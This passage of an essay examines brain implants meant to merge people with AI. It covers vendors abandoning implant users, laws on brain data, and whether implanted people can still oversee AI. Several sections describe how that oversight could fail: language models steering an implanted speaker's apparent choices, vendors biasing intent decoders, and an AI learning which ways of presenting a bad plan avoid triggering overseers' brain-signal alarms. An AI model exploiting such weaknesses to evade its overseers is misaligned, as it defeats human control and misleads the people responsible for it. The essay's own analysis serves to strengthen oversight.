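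Tolerating people who refused to merge would be harder if everyone's safety depended on nearly everyone joining. A government might decide that unmerged people were a danger because they could run separate AI systems or fall under the influence of one, which would give it a reason to force implants on them. Forced surgery would be a grave wrong, and it would probably fail to achieve the plan's purpose, which is to give people and machines shared aims. The device might do little without the person's cooperation, just as a cochlear implant might do little for a child whose family never wanted it. Someone forced to merge would also start out with aims opposed to those of the people in charge.

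## Dependence on the companies that make implants

People who get an implant depend on the company that makes it for parts, software and repairs as long as they use it, which may be for the rest of their lives. Several of these companies have closed or dropped a product while people still had it in their bodies. An implant that connected its user to an AI would make the user more dependent, because the company could also change how the AI behaved.

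### What users need after surgery

The part of a cochlear implant inside the head can work for decades, but the processor outside wears out, breaks or gets lost, and without it the user hears nothing through the implant. Someone with a deep brain stimulator needs a clinician who can adjust its pulses with the vendor's software, and a surgeon to replace the pulse generator when a non-rechargeable battery runs down. If the pulses stop, the symptoms return. A former trial participant whose stimulator relieved severe depression said, "If this turns off, I get sick again." *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which some patients became worse after stimulation stopped than they had been before the operation.

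An implant that has stopped working can still make it harder for a patient to get an MRI scan. The scanner's magnet and radio waves can move or heat metal parts, so doctors need the manufacturer's instructions before they scan someone with an implant. If nobody can supply them, the patient may have to go without the scan or have the device removed.

Most hospitals with a cardiology department can look after a heart pacemaker. Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*, point out that many implants in the nervous system need specially trained staff even to adjust settings or change a battery, and such staff may work at only a few centres. Patents and copyright can stop anyone but the manufacturer from altering the software. Switching to another company's device may mean more surgery, and replacing an obsolete spinal cord stimulator costs $40,000 by one estimate.

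### Vendors that closed or withdrew

The best-known case is Second Sight, the Californian maker of the Argus II retinal implant. It began phasing out the device in 2019, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, and laid off most of its staff in 2020 when it nearly ran out of money. More than 350 blind people had its implants. In February 2022 it announced a merger with a company developing implants to deliver drugs.

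A user can lose artificial sight without warning. Barbara Campbell was changing trains in a New York subway station when she heard three beeps and the patches of light and dark from her Argus II disappeared, according to an investigation by *IEEE Spectrum* that Science Friday reproduces. Any implant can fail, but after the layoffs a broken wire could end a user's artificial sight permanently. Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business, leaving patients "in the dark"* (2022) adds that an Argus that no longer works could interfere with MRI scans and be painful or expensive to remove.

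Second Sight was not unusual. *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*, by Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues, describes eight companies, including these six, that failed or stopped supporting their users.

| Vendor | Purpose of the implant | Year of closure, bankruptcy or withdrawal | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroControl | Hand movement after spinal injury | 2001 | over 250 |
| NeuroVista | Warning of epileptic seizures | 2013 | 15 |
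| Autonomic Technologies | Relief of cluster headaches | 2019 | over 700 |
| Nuvectra | Relief of chronic pain | 2019 | over 3,000 |
| Retina Implant | Artificial vision | 2019 | 38 |
| Second Sight | Artificial vision | 2020 | about 350 |

A treatment can help its users and still not earn enough to keep its maker in business. Most of these devices worked at least fairly well. NeuroVista's device met its technical goals in 11 of 15 people, and 14 of 15 participants in a Retina Implant trial could perceive light better.

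NeuroVista's implant recorded brain activity and warned its users when a seizure was likely. One user, an Australian named Rita Leggett, had had violent, unpredictable seizures since early childhood. In the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, the ethicist Frederic Gilbert said that she had barely been able to leave the house. The warnings let her prepare. When NeuroVista ran out of money, nobody remained to monitor the device or replace its batteries, and the company advised all participants to have it removed. Leggett's husband offered to buy hers. According to Saver and Saver, NeuroVista refused, partly because the device contained proprietary parts. Surgeons then removed it, though she had very much wanted to keep it.

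Gilbert and colleagues interviewed a NeuroVista participant over six years for *How I became myself after merging with a computer*. The participant felt more capable and more continuous as a person with the implant, but had no right to keep it and suffered lasting trauma after losing it. This is a single case, and others in the trial may have felt differently, but it is probably the closest on record to the experience Musk hopes merging will give people, in which the machine feels like part of the self.

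When Autonomic Technologies collapsed at the end of 2019, its users still had their implants but lost access to the software that adjusts them. The implant sits behind the cheek and stimulates a cluster of nerves to relieve severe headaches, for which ordinary painkillers may do little. In a feature for *Nature*, Drew describes one user, Markus Möllmann-Bohle, who had up to eight attacks a day, each lasting an hour, before he heard about the implant. Neurotech Reports, a trade newsletter, wrote that the company "appears to have vanished from the scene" for reasons that were not public. Users regained access to the software only after another company bought the rights to it and the FDA gave the device a status that speeds up its review.

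Patients can also lose support when the company that made their implant is financially healthy. St. Jude Medical stopped BROADEN, a trial of brain stimulation for severe depression, after finding no significant benefit over a comparison group at six months. Forty-four participants believed the stimulation had helped them and asked to keep their stimulators. As promised, the company paid for either removal or a rechargeable battery, but it did not pay for maintenance or further surgery, which some participants could not afford. A company can reasonably stop developing a treatment that fails on average, but patients who believe, rightly or not, that it works for them still have implants that need maintenance.

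The PRIMA retinal chip nearly joined this list. Its original maker, the French company Pixium Vision, agreed in 2021 to merge with Second Sight, but Second Sight pulled out. Pixium became insolvent around the end of 2023, when the participants in its main trial already had the implant. Science Corporation bought PRIMA in 2024 and carried on with it. The participants were fortunate that their device still looked like a promising product. Second Sight had already stopped making the Argus II by the time it needed rescuing, so a buyer would have had to support 350 people with no product to sell.

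### Why cochlear implants have done better

Cochlear has supported its first commercial implant, the Nucleus 22, for about four decades. In 2015 the FDA approved a modern processor for it, and Cochlear (2015) said some of the people who could upgrade had worn their implants for more than 20 years. The upgrade gave them wireless sound and better noise reduction without another operation, because all the newer electronics were in the part outside the head.

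This design helps, but the Argus II also had replaceable glasses and an external processor, and its users still lost their support. The number of users matters more. Suppose a vendor needs $5 million a year for engineers, spare parts and regulatory paperwork, however many users it has. That is about $14,000 per user with 350 users, but only $250 with 20,000. Supporting old implants also brings in money when there are many users, because they need a new processor every several years, and in many countries an insurer or health service pays for it. In Australia, for instance, people under 26 may qualify for a publicly funded upgrade every five or six years, according to a funding guide from Cochlear.

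Cochlear's takeover of Oticon Medical's users was a good test of this dependence. Oticon Medical, part of the Danish hearing company Demant, was the smallest of Europe's four main suppliers of cochlear implants. The European Commission's *Case M.10966* (2023) recounts that in October 2021 Oticon Medical found serious faults in its main range and recalled about 4,000 implants. Sales were already falling and the business was losing money, probably because it was too small. In April 2022, Demant announced that it would stop making hearing implants and sell the business to Cochlear. The recall ended the following month, but by then Oticon Medical was supplying little besides repairs, replacements, and second implants for people who already had one of its devices.

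Cochlear took over Oticon Medical's cochlear implant business in May 2024 at a "zero headline purchase price", according to HHTM's *Cochlear Completes Acquisition of Oticon Medical's Cochlear Implant Business from Demant* (2024). It gained 20,000 users and promised to develop processors that would let the "vast majority" of them move to its own technology, as Medical Device Network reports. Some users may not be able to move, and Cochlear offers repairs and replacements of existing Oticon equipment only "for as long as feasible". The two companies also process sound differently. Switching may affect sound quality and how well users understand speech, according to Clinical Trials Finder's listing of a trial in which Oticon users compare the two methods in a single three-hour visit.

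Competition regulators did less to protect these users than the companies' arguments might suggest. Cochlear and Demant told the British regulator in their *Parties joint response* that no other buyer could provide lifelong support. The regulator did not accept that Oticon's business would otherwise have closed. According to Clifford Chance's *Recent CMA Healthcare & Life Sciences Merger Cases* (2023), the regulator concluded that Demant would have kept the business or sold it to someone else. If so, the users would probably have had some support either way, because a business with 20,000 users is worth keeping open.

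The same economics leave users with little choice of vendor. By 2022 Cochlear was selling 60 to 70% of new cochlear implants in France and Spain and over 90% in Denmark and Ireland, and only two other large suppliers remained in Europe. Users may be unable to bargain with a vendor large enough to be reliable.

Even reliable vendors stop supporting equipment that still works. Cochlear stopped selling parts for its Nucleus 6 processor in March 2023, according to Cochlear's *Need some help with your Nucleus® 6 Sound Processor?*. It did the same for the Kanso 1 in September 2025. In January 2026 it stopped providing most repairs and parts in the United States for the Nucleus 7, launched in 2017. It makes an exception for people with the old Nucleus 22 implant, since it has no newer processor for them. It also honours warranties, and repairs processors less than five years old for people on Medicare,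 the American public insurance for older people. Everyone else has to replace a broken Nucleus 7, and insurers commonly want evidence that the old processor works badly before they pay for a new one.

People without insurance may be unable to replace old processors. *Evaluating the Clinical- and Cost-Effectiveness of Cochlear Implant Sound Processor Upgrades* (2025) followed 304 Australians, with an average age of 77, who had old processors and no way to fund new ones. The government paid for their upgrades. The participants then understood speech in noise better, though most of that improvement depended on a new noise-reduction feature. The economic analysis found that the upgrades were worth their cost mainly because they prevented total failure. In interviews, users said they were relieved of the fear that their hearing might suddenly stop. Of the 340 new processors, 296 were Nucleus 7s,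 the model that Cochlear stopped repairing for most Americans less than five years after the study began.

### When the vendor also supplies the AI

An old processor keeps behaving as it did when its owner got it, but newer devices can change after surgery. In July 2025 the FDA approved Cochlear's Nexa system, which Cochlear (2025) describes as the first cochlear implant whose internal software the company can upgrade. Upgrades could spare people an operation and fix faults that doctors discover later. They also give the company continuing influence over what a device inside someone's body does.

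An AI model in an implant would give the vendor far more to change. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with a new one, GPT-5. Some users attached to an older model, GPT-4o, complained so much that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. These users could switch to another company's chatbot, but they could not get GPT-4o there. Switching would be much harder for someone whose brain had spent years learning to work with one model through an implant.

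Musk already controls both Neuralink, which makes implants, and the AI company that makes the chatbot Grok. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that he had used Grok to help draft written answers and that he took responsibility for the content. He also used an AI program that listened to conversations and suggested replies for him to choose from. Such help is valuable to someone who writes slowly. Smith reaches these programs through a cursor and could use a rival's instead, so his implant doesn't tie him to Grok. But Neuralink could make Grok the easiest choice, or the only one, in a later product.

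OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, the company that Altman co-founded to link brains and AI, and says the two will work together on AI models. It says brain interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". OpenAI might therefore help build the software that infers what a user wants and also sell the AI that carries it out. Merge Labs has no product yet, and neither company has said that Merge Labs' devices would work only with OpenAI's models.

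Interpreting a noisy signal gives the vendor a quiet way to influence the result. Software that has to choose between two possible intentions, A and B, can combine the evidence from the brain with an estimate, made in advance, of how likely each one is:

odds of A over B = (advance odds of A over B) × (strength of the signal for A over B)

The weaker a brain signal is, the more the software's choice depends on the vendor's assumptions. Suppose a user wants a taxi from firm A, and the signal fits A twice as well as firm B. If the software starts with even odds, it picks A. If the vendor has a deal with B and sets the starting odds at 3 to 1 in B's favour, the final odds are 3 to 2 for B, and the software picks B. If the signal fit A 20 times as well as B, the software would still pick A despite the same bias, at odds of 20 to 3. The user could spot a wrong choice if the software asked for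 confirmation, but a vendor that promises effortless control has a reason to make it ask rarely.

No maker of brain implants is known to sell its users' attention in this way, but implant makers would have the same incentive to do so as other software companies. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and promised to label them and keep them from affecting ChatGPT's answers. A brain implant would make its user's attention more valuable to advertisers, because its recordings might show whether a product pleased or disgusted the user even if they said nothing about it.

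Musk wants everyone to be able to merge with AI so that no single AI can rule. Yet if a billion people had implants from two or three vendors, each vendor could change part of how hundreds of millions of people think with one update. A government that controlled a vendor could do the same. Wide access to implants would spread the benefits of AI, but it would spread control over AI only if users could choose, inspect or replace the model their implant relied on.

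### Money, designs and duties after trials

The simplest protection against a vendor's failure is money set aside in advance. Saver and Saver want the ethics boards that approve trials to require a bond, insurance or a separate fund for later care, so that the money is still available if the company goes bankrupt. They also suggest commitments that would bind any company that takes over the product. These measures would have helped in several of the cases above. If nobody has the parts or knows how to repair an implant, the fund could still pay for removal or another treatment.

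Repairs need designs as well as money. Kouvas and colleagues suggest that vendors deposit technical documents and software with a trusted third party, who would release them if the vendor failed. This arrangement is known as escrow. After Nuvectra's bankruptcy, the company that bought its designs made them available to others developing similar stimulators. Escrow could work well for a simple brain-computer interface. The table of weights in Singer-Clark and colleagues' cursor decoder, for example, holds only 1,024 numbers and would fit on a few sheets of paper.

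A large AI model is much harder to hand over. It needs expensive computers and people to run them, and the model may be its owner's most valuable asset, which creditors would want to sell. A vendor could avoid this problem by using a model that anyone may download, which another company could keep running. Users would be safer still if an implant could work with several models.

Common standards for batteries and connectors would let one company repair another's devices. Kouvas and colleagues compare such standards to the European rule that made USB-C the standard charging port. But a standard chosen too early can lock in poor technology, and nobody yet knows the best way to connect to a brain. Standards for batteries and data formats would probably do less harm than standards for electrodes.

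People in trials are in the weakest position, because their device may never reach the market. American courts have so far refused to give them a right to continued treatment. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Parkinson's patients who wanted the company Amgen to keep supplying an experimental drug that reached their brains through implanted tubes. According to Foulkes and colleagues, the court found that Amgen had no contract with the patients because it was not a party to the consent forms they had signed.

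Ethical rules set a higher standard than the courts do. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on medical research, says that before a trial begins, sponsors and researchers should arrange for participants to have access to helpful treatments after it ends. Some grants from the US National Institutes of Health now require a long-term care plan. In an international survey that Foulkes and colleagues cite, 88% of researchers running implant trials said they had included a plan for later access in their ethics applications, and 77% had included one in their consent forms. But a plan may be only a warning that patients will have to pay, and patients may not take it in. In another study, about a third could not recall discussing post-trial access, even when researchers asked them within days or weeks of the conversation.

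Researchers disagree about whether brain implants need rules of their own. Foulkes and colleagues think they do, because the devices require brain surgery, create lasting dependence and can become part of a person's identity. Saver and Saver reply that heart implants and some drugs also give people back their lives, and that costly duties for brain implants alone would push companies towards other products. That risk is a serious worry for patients, who can't benefit from a treatment that no company develops. It matters much less for healthy people, who would lose little by waiting until a vendor could guarantee support. It is therefore fair to ask for stronger guarantees from a vendor that wants to put a device in a healthy brain than from one treating paralysis.

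### Laws on brain data

Funds and escrow protect users when a vendor disappears, but users also need protection from a vendor that stays in business. Saver and Saver explain that HIPAA, the main federal medical privacy law, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and some of their partners, so it may not cover brain data that goes straight to a manufacturer. Many Americans probably assume that medical privacy law covers their implants.

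In 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity, and information drawn from it, in its constitution. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets that record brain waves, to delete the data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment. The ruling shows that a court can enforce such a right against a foreign company, although deleting one customer's data is a small demand.

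Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana followed in 2025. Colorado's law generally requires companies to get consent before they use such data, while California's lets people limit how companies use it. But Colorado's definition covers biological data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone, so the law might not apply to a company that analyses brain signals only to guess a person's mood.

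Some lawyers doubt that brain data needs special treatment, since search histories and phone locations can also reveal a lot about someone. Today's implants may give their users more privacy. Before his operation, Noland Arbaugh needed someone's help with almost everything he did on a computer, and Saver and Saver quote him saying that life without that independence meant "no control, no privacy". The case for special rules would be much stronger for a device that recorded reactions its user never chose to express.

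These laws deal with what companies do with data, so they would not stop a vendor from changing the model that interprets a user's intentions. A right to refuse updates would help, but it would be risky to use, because a device that gets no updates keeps any security flaws that hackers find. Laws that rely on consent have a further weakness, because a person who speaks through an implant may have to accept new terms to keep speaking.

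## Whether people with implants can still oversee AI

A person who can't refuse a vendor's terms without losing their voice is badly placed to oversee the AI in their own implant. Oversight would be far harder for people who merged with AI, because they would have to check and correct systems much more capable than a speech decoder, through a device that might be changing how they think.

This kind of oversight requires the overseer to understand what the AI is doing, judge it independently, and be able to refuse or stop it before the harm is done.

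The European Union has written most of this into its AI Act. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Article 14 doesn't set a time limit for halting it, but oversight is hardly effective if the overseer always acts too late.

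Most companies don't have to comply with the EU AI Act's oversight rules yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment gave makers of stand-alone high-risk systems another 16 months but didn't change their oversight duties. The rules fit an official who checks a facial-recognition match on a screen better than an overseer who has part of the system inside their head.

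Philosophers have worked on the same problem under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests for it. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people it acts for. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for the result. Musk's extra layer is meant to pass the tracking test, since it would serve its owner's wants as the cortex serves the limbic system. The tracing test looks harder to pass, because a merged person might not know whether the brain or the machine had made a decision.

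In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) proposes a rule for how much control to hand over to a device. The device may choose the means to a goal, as a driver-assistance system does. It may also choose between goals within a broader aim, as a self-driving car does when it picks a detour, but only if the user can "comprehend, assess, challenge, or interrupt" what it does. Moral decisions should stay with people. Richter's argument is conceptual, so whether anyone with an implant can meet these requirements has to be tested separately.

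### Two machines to understand

Someone who oversees an AI through an implant has to understand the implant as well as the AI. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that a person who types can see at once whether a letter is wrong, while the user of a brain-computer interface may have no way of knowing that the software misread them. This overstates the problem with today's devices, which mostly show their results as a cursor or a line of text. It will apply to devices that act on a signal without showing the user anything first.

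Decoders can also fail in ways a user might not expect. In *Don't put words in my mouth*, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) worked with five people who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for epilepsy treatment. They trained a decoder for each person on brain activity recorded while that person spoke or silently mouthed the syllables of the musical scale. They then ran the decoder on brain activity recorded while the same person watched a woman say the syllables. Decoders that were very good at detecting a person's own speech could produce syllables when that person was only listening.

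An overseer listening to an AI's proposal through such a device might therefore seem to be repeating it. The fault looks fixable, because Schippers and colleagues also trained software to tell hearing from speaking and resting with high accuracy, but someone first had to think of looking for the fault.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues predict a similar problem as implants age. When electrodes stop working, the AI will probably fill in the missing signals from what it has learned about the user, so the device will seem to work as well as ever. At some point the software would output intentions the user never had. The researchers have no data on how often this happens, but a vendor could detect it by regularly testing the decoder on tasks with known answers.

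Understanding the AI itself is harder, and an implant does little to help, since people take in ideas at about the same speed however the information arrives. Kitamura, whose formal model limits consent to what the brain can process, also describes a scenario in which AI keeps improving and people adopt only as much augmentation as they need to keep up. In that scenario, implants alone are no longer enough after a certain date. The scenario isn't based on measurements, so it can't be used to estimate that date.

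### Which state should decide

The strongest evidence on independent judgement is the case of a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease, which Albert Leentjens and colleagues described in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years after he received a deep brain stimulator, the 62-year-old was in hospital with mania. The stimulation had caused it, and a mood stabiliser did not relieve it. He behaved chaotically, had grand ideas about himself and had run up serious debts. His doctors judged him unable to make decisions about his care.

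When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood became normal and he understood his situation again, but his Parkinson's symptoms came back so badly that he could not leave his bed. No setting relieved those symptoms without making him manic. Leentjens (2017) later explained that the range of settings between too little movement and too little self-control had narrowed as the disease advanced. The man could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself.

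The doctors asked him while the stimulation was not affecting his judgement. He chose the stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the psychiatric ward, as he wished.

Philosophers disagree about what his choice meant. Walter Glannon treats it as a paradox of autonomy, since the man used his ability to decide in order to give it up. Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt more like himself with the stimulator on. Richter objects that Kraemer is guessing, because nobody has published the man's own reasons. He may simply have preferred walking to lying in bed.

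The doctors were surely right to ask him in the state in which he could understand the options. But he had a clear-headed state to return to, and people around him could recognise mania when they saw it. An overseer of advanced AI might have neither advantage. With the implant on, the overseer might be under the AI's influence, which could be far harder to notice than mania. Switching it off would make them more independent but less able to follow what the AI was doing, so neither state would be the obvious one to trust.

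Switching off the device doesn't always restore a patient's earlier state of mind either. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes another patient, whose doctors turned on extra electrodes nine months after surgery and saw no immediate change in his mental state. A week after he went home, his family reported that he was irritable and preoccupied with gambling. He refused to return to have the device adjusted, and police later caught him driving dangerously. By then he believed his doctors were conspiring against him with senior police officers. When the doctors turned the stimulator off, his movement problems returned at once, but the mania continued.

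His family noticed what he could not. People who most need their implants checked may refuse, so an overseer's own report of feeling fine is weak evidence that they are fine.

Such cases are uncommon. Toker Ugurlu (2014), in *Mania Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, cites rates of up to 41% for cognitive problems after deep brain stimulation, 8% for depression and 4% for a mild form of mania. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also cause all of these, so it is hard to know how much the device is responsible for. Robyn Bluhm and colleagues have criticised philosophers for focusing on extreme changes of personality instead of the more ordinary adjustments that patients describe. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues went further in 2018, calling the literature on personality change a "bubble" that rested on very little first-hand research.

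The critics are probably right about patients in general. But rare failures matter for oversight, and these came from pulses that nobody designed to alter the patient's mind. The evidence is most relevant to implants that stimulate circuits for mood and motivation, and has little relevance to a device that only records from the motor cortex.

People without implants don't judge AI very independently either. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with help from what the radiologists were told was an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the system's suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from 80% to 20%. A fair test of overseers with implants would compare them with people like these radiologists, who have no implants but are still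 influenced by AI.

### Whose words, whose choice

An overseer needs to know which decisions were their own. But people's sense of having done something seems to depend largely on whether the result was what they expected.

*Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) draws on interviews by Johannes Kögel and colleagues with nine users of brain-computer interfaces. When a device worked well, users described its actions as their own. One recalled switching from talking about the robotic arm to saying "I moved my arm". When the device made a mistake, they tended to blame themselves. One user got cross over a wrong command, assuming that poor concentration had caused it. An overseer with the same habit might take the blame for the machine's error.

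Devices that work badly have the opposite effect. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, a test of a headset worn on the scalp, all seven participants felt they had only partial or low control, and some attributed their actions to the computer. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* describes an experiment with a paralysed man whose implant moved his hand by stimulating his muscles. His ratings of how much he had caused each movement rose and fell with motor cortex activity that reflected whether the feedback matched his command. These are small studies of movement, but they suggest that smooth, expected results would make users feel in charge whether or not they were.

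People may misattribute judgements even more easily than movements. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down.

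Speech implants give AI many chances to influence the user, because a language model helps choose the words. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes control over whether something is said, and its general content, from control over how the sentence unfolds. The second kind is harder to preserve, since people often begin a sentence without knowing how it will end. A model that fills in the gaps can produce something close enough for the speaker to accept, thinking "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" The speaker may then come to hold the view they seem to have expressed.

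Some evidence for this last step comes from people using ordinary keyboards. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those participants were more likely to argue for that side and to favour it in a later survey.

Shared control also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If a decoded sentence approves a dangerous action, the user can blame the model, which can't be punished, and the vendor can point out that the user didn't object. The same doubt applies to medical consent, because doctors hope to use speech implants to ask paralysed patients about life-sustaining treatment, and a slight change in the meaning of a patient's answer could be fatal.

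Defenders of language models reply that the models give users more control overall, because decoding without them is so inaccurate that less of what the user means would get through. This argument is convincing for everyday conversation but less so for oversight, because a language model favours likely words, and an overseer's most important message may be an objection that nobody expected.

A separate signal for approving and refusing would avoid much of the trouble. With the cursor that Singer-Clark and colleagues tested, the user picked the right target in 93% of tries without help from a language model. If errors were independent, requiring the same selection three times in a row would let a wrong answer through about once in 3,000 decisions, but each decision would take three times as long.

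These findings bear on a dispute from November 2026. Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, expect people to hand decisions over to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases they should. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and contrasted AI that governs a society with AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Richter's levels support such a distinction. But the whole argument rests on the assumption that people would notice when they handed a decision over. Someone whose implant finished their thoughts might hand decisions over gradually and still believe they had made every one themselves.

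### What it costs to switch off

A stop button protects people only if the overseer can safely press it. Article 14's "safe state" is easy to picture for a factory machine, but turning off an implant may be dangerous. In rare cases, a sudden loss of deep brain stimulation is life-threatening.

Switching off an implant can also cause harm gradually. MDedge's *More Nuanced Directions for Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a trial for a psychiatric illness in which doctors switched off the stimulators of patients who had responded well, without telling them when. The patients relapsed over about two weeks and improved again after the stimulation resumed, though not immediately. Patients like these have a strong reason to keep the device on, even if they have doubts about it.

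An overseer who relied on an implant to follow an AI would lose that ability if they switched the implant off, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. A person who speaks through an implant would also be unable to tell anyone why they had switched it off. The AI therefore needs a separate off switch that works without the implant, such as a switch on the wall.

Trial participants often agree before surgery that the device will be taken out when the study ends. Zhao and Lin accept that such consent can be valid, but argue that it shouldn't settle the matter years later, when the person may experience the device as part of themselves. They want researchers to ask again at intervals, and to let people leave a study without giving up the implant. Their evidence is a few small interview studies and the case of a person who lost NeuroVista's seizure-warning device when the company failed. They don't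 say how many users come to see an implant as part of themselves.

The proposal seems right for patients. A competent person's present wishes normally outweigh their old ones, and Zhao and Lin warn against assuming that people have lost their autonomy merely because an implant changed their preferences. In an overseer of AI, however, successful manipulation would also look like a change of preferences. Society might want the power to respond, but forcing surgery on a competent person would be a terrible way to do so. It could instead remove the overseer from the job and leave the implant, which is part of the person, in place. Overseers could agree beforehand that others may suspend their authority at any time.

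### Stopping it in time

An overseer has to notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the damage is irreversible:

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

An implant mainly shortens the time to act. If someone needs 30 seconds to see that a plan is dangerous and a fifth of a second to press a button, removing the button press saves less than 1% of the total time.

In 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the company lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff could have shut the system down, but they spent the time trying to work out what was wrong, and one of their attempted repairs made it worse. They needed to understand the problem faster, and a quicker way to enter commands would not have helped them do that.

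Overseers have less time to intervene when the AI acts on their own brain signals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues imagine a robotic arm whose software detects the brain preparing to move before the user is aware of intending to. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested people with a game in which they tried to press a pedal while a light was green. A computer watched their brain activity and turned the light red when it predicted a press. Participants could cancel the movement if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. If it changed later, they could not help starting to move. A device that acted on early signs of preparation could therefore carry out a movement that its user would otherwise have cancelled.

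Asking the user to approve everything would solve this but would make many devices useless. Richter discusses a paper by Andreas Schönau and colleagues in which an imaginary woman called Cora has an implant that detects and treats depression automatically. At a funeral, it might lift a sadness that she ought to feel. Richter would like the device to ask her first, but admits this is impractical if it adjusts itself several times a day.

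The sensible compromise is to require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. A cursor can move a hundred times a second without permission, because its user can steer it back. A bank transfer or a change to the implant's own software should wait for a person's approval. This would slow AI down only where a mistake would last, but someone would have to sort the actions correctly in advance.

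### A machine with a duty of loyalty

If users can't watch every decision, the law could require the software to act in their interest. The law already requires fiduciaries, such as doctors and trustees, to put another person's interests first because that person can't easily check their work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want AI in brain interfaces to meet three fiduciary duties. Loyalty means not favouring the vendor or anyone else over the user, care means competent design and testing, and confidentiality means revealing as little brain data as possible.

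They propose building these duties into the software. One model would decode the brain signals and suggest an action. A separate "guardian model" would check each suggestion against written rules and block any that broke them. For the robotic arm, the guardian could let early brain activity make the system more responsive, but would block any movement until the user consciously intended it. Experts would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases. Outside review boards, enforceable legal duties and continuing checks for gradual drift would support it.

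Bhattacharjee and colleagues report no test of this design with users. Some of it looks practical. Engineers can check whether a device sends raw brain recordings to an advertiser, and a rule against favouring the vendor's partners would address software that chooses a taxi firm for the vendor's benefit. "The user's best interest" is much harder to define. A guardian trained on experts' ratings could learn to please the experts, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, and someone would then need to oversee it.

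The proposal has a further limit for AI safety, because a fiduciary serves one person, while an overseer of powerful AI acts for everyone the AI could harm. A perfectly loyal implant would help a reckless user carry out reckless decisions more efficiently. People can't oversee AI if they can't trust their own implants, but the proposal addresses bad vendors better than it addresses dangerous AI.

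### How implants could improve oversight

None of this proves that overseers with implants would be worse than those without. Faster communication would help a little, though only temporarily. More interestingly, an implant might pick up what an overseer has noticed but not yet said.

When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic signal within a fraction of a second. In 2017 Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues in Boston used this signal to correct a robot that was sorting objects into two bins. A person wearing a cap of electrodes watched the robot, and when the software detected the error signal, the robot switched to the other bin. The software made many mistakes, and the task had only two possible answers. Still, an alarm that went off when several overseers sensed that something was wrong, even if none had said so, could give them more time to investigate. Similar recordings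 might show that an overseer was too tired to pay attention.

Both uses need only a device that reads brain signals, perhaps one worn on the head as in Boston, so the overseer's judgement would stay about as independent as that of anyone working at a screen. But an AI with access to the recordings could learn which ways of presenting a bad plan cause no alarm, so the recordings would have to go to the other overseers and never to the system they were checking.

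People can also depend on an implant and still be severe critics of the company behind it. Users of the Argus II retinal implant told reporters how its maker had abandoned them. Ian Burkhart, who used a brain implant to move his paralysed hand in an Ohio trial, went on to found a coalition in which users press for better treatment of people like themselves. Users also know things about a device that no outside inspector would discover. But neither implant supplied its users with opinions, so these examples are less reassuring about one that did.

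### Overseers who fail together

Having several overseers helps protect against the weaknesses of any one. Article 14 already requires this for some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Two people give much less protection if the same fault can mislead both. Suppose that each overseer misses a dangerous action with probability p when their implant works properly, and that in a share c of cases a fault in the vendor's system blinds all of its users at once. The chance that all n overseers miss the danger is

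c + (1 − c) · pⁿ

Adding overseers shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The table uses assumed values of 10% for p and 2% for c. The overseer without an implant is assumed to be much worse than the others, missing 30% of dangers.

| Overseers | Chance that all miss the danger |
|---|---|
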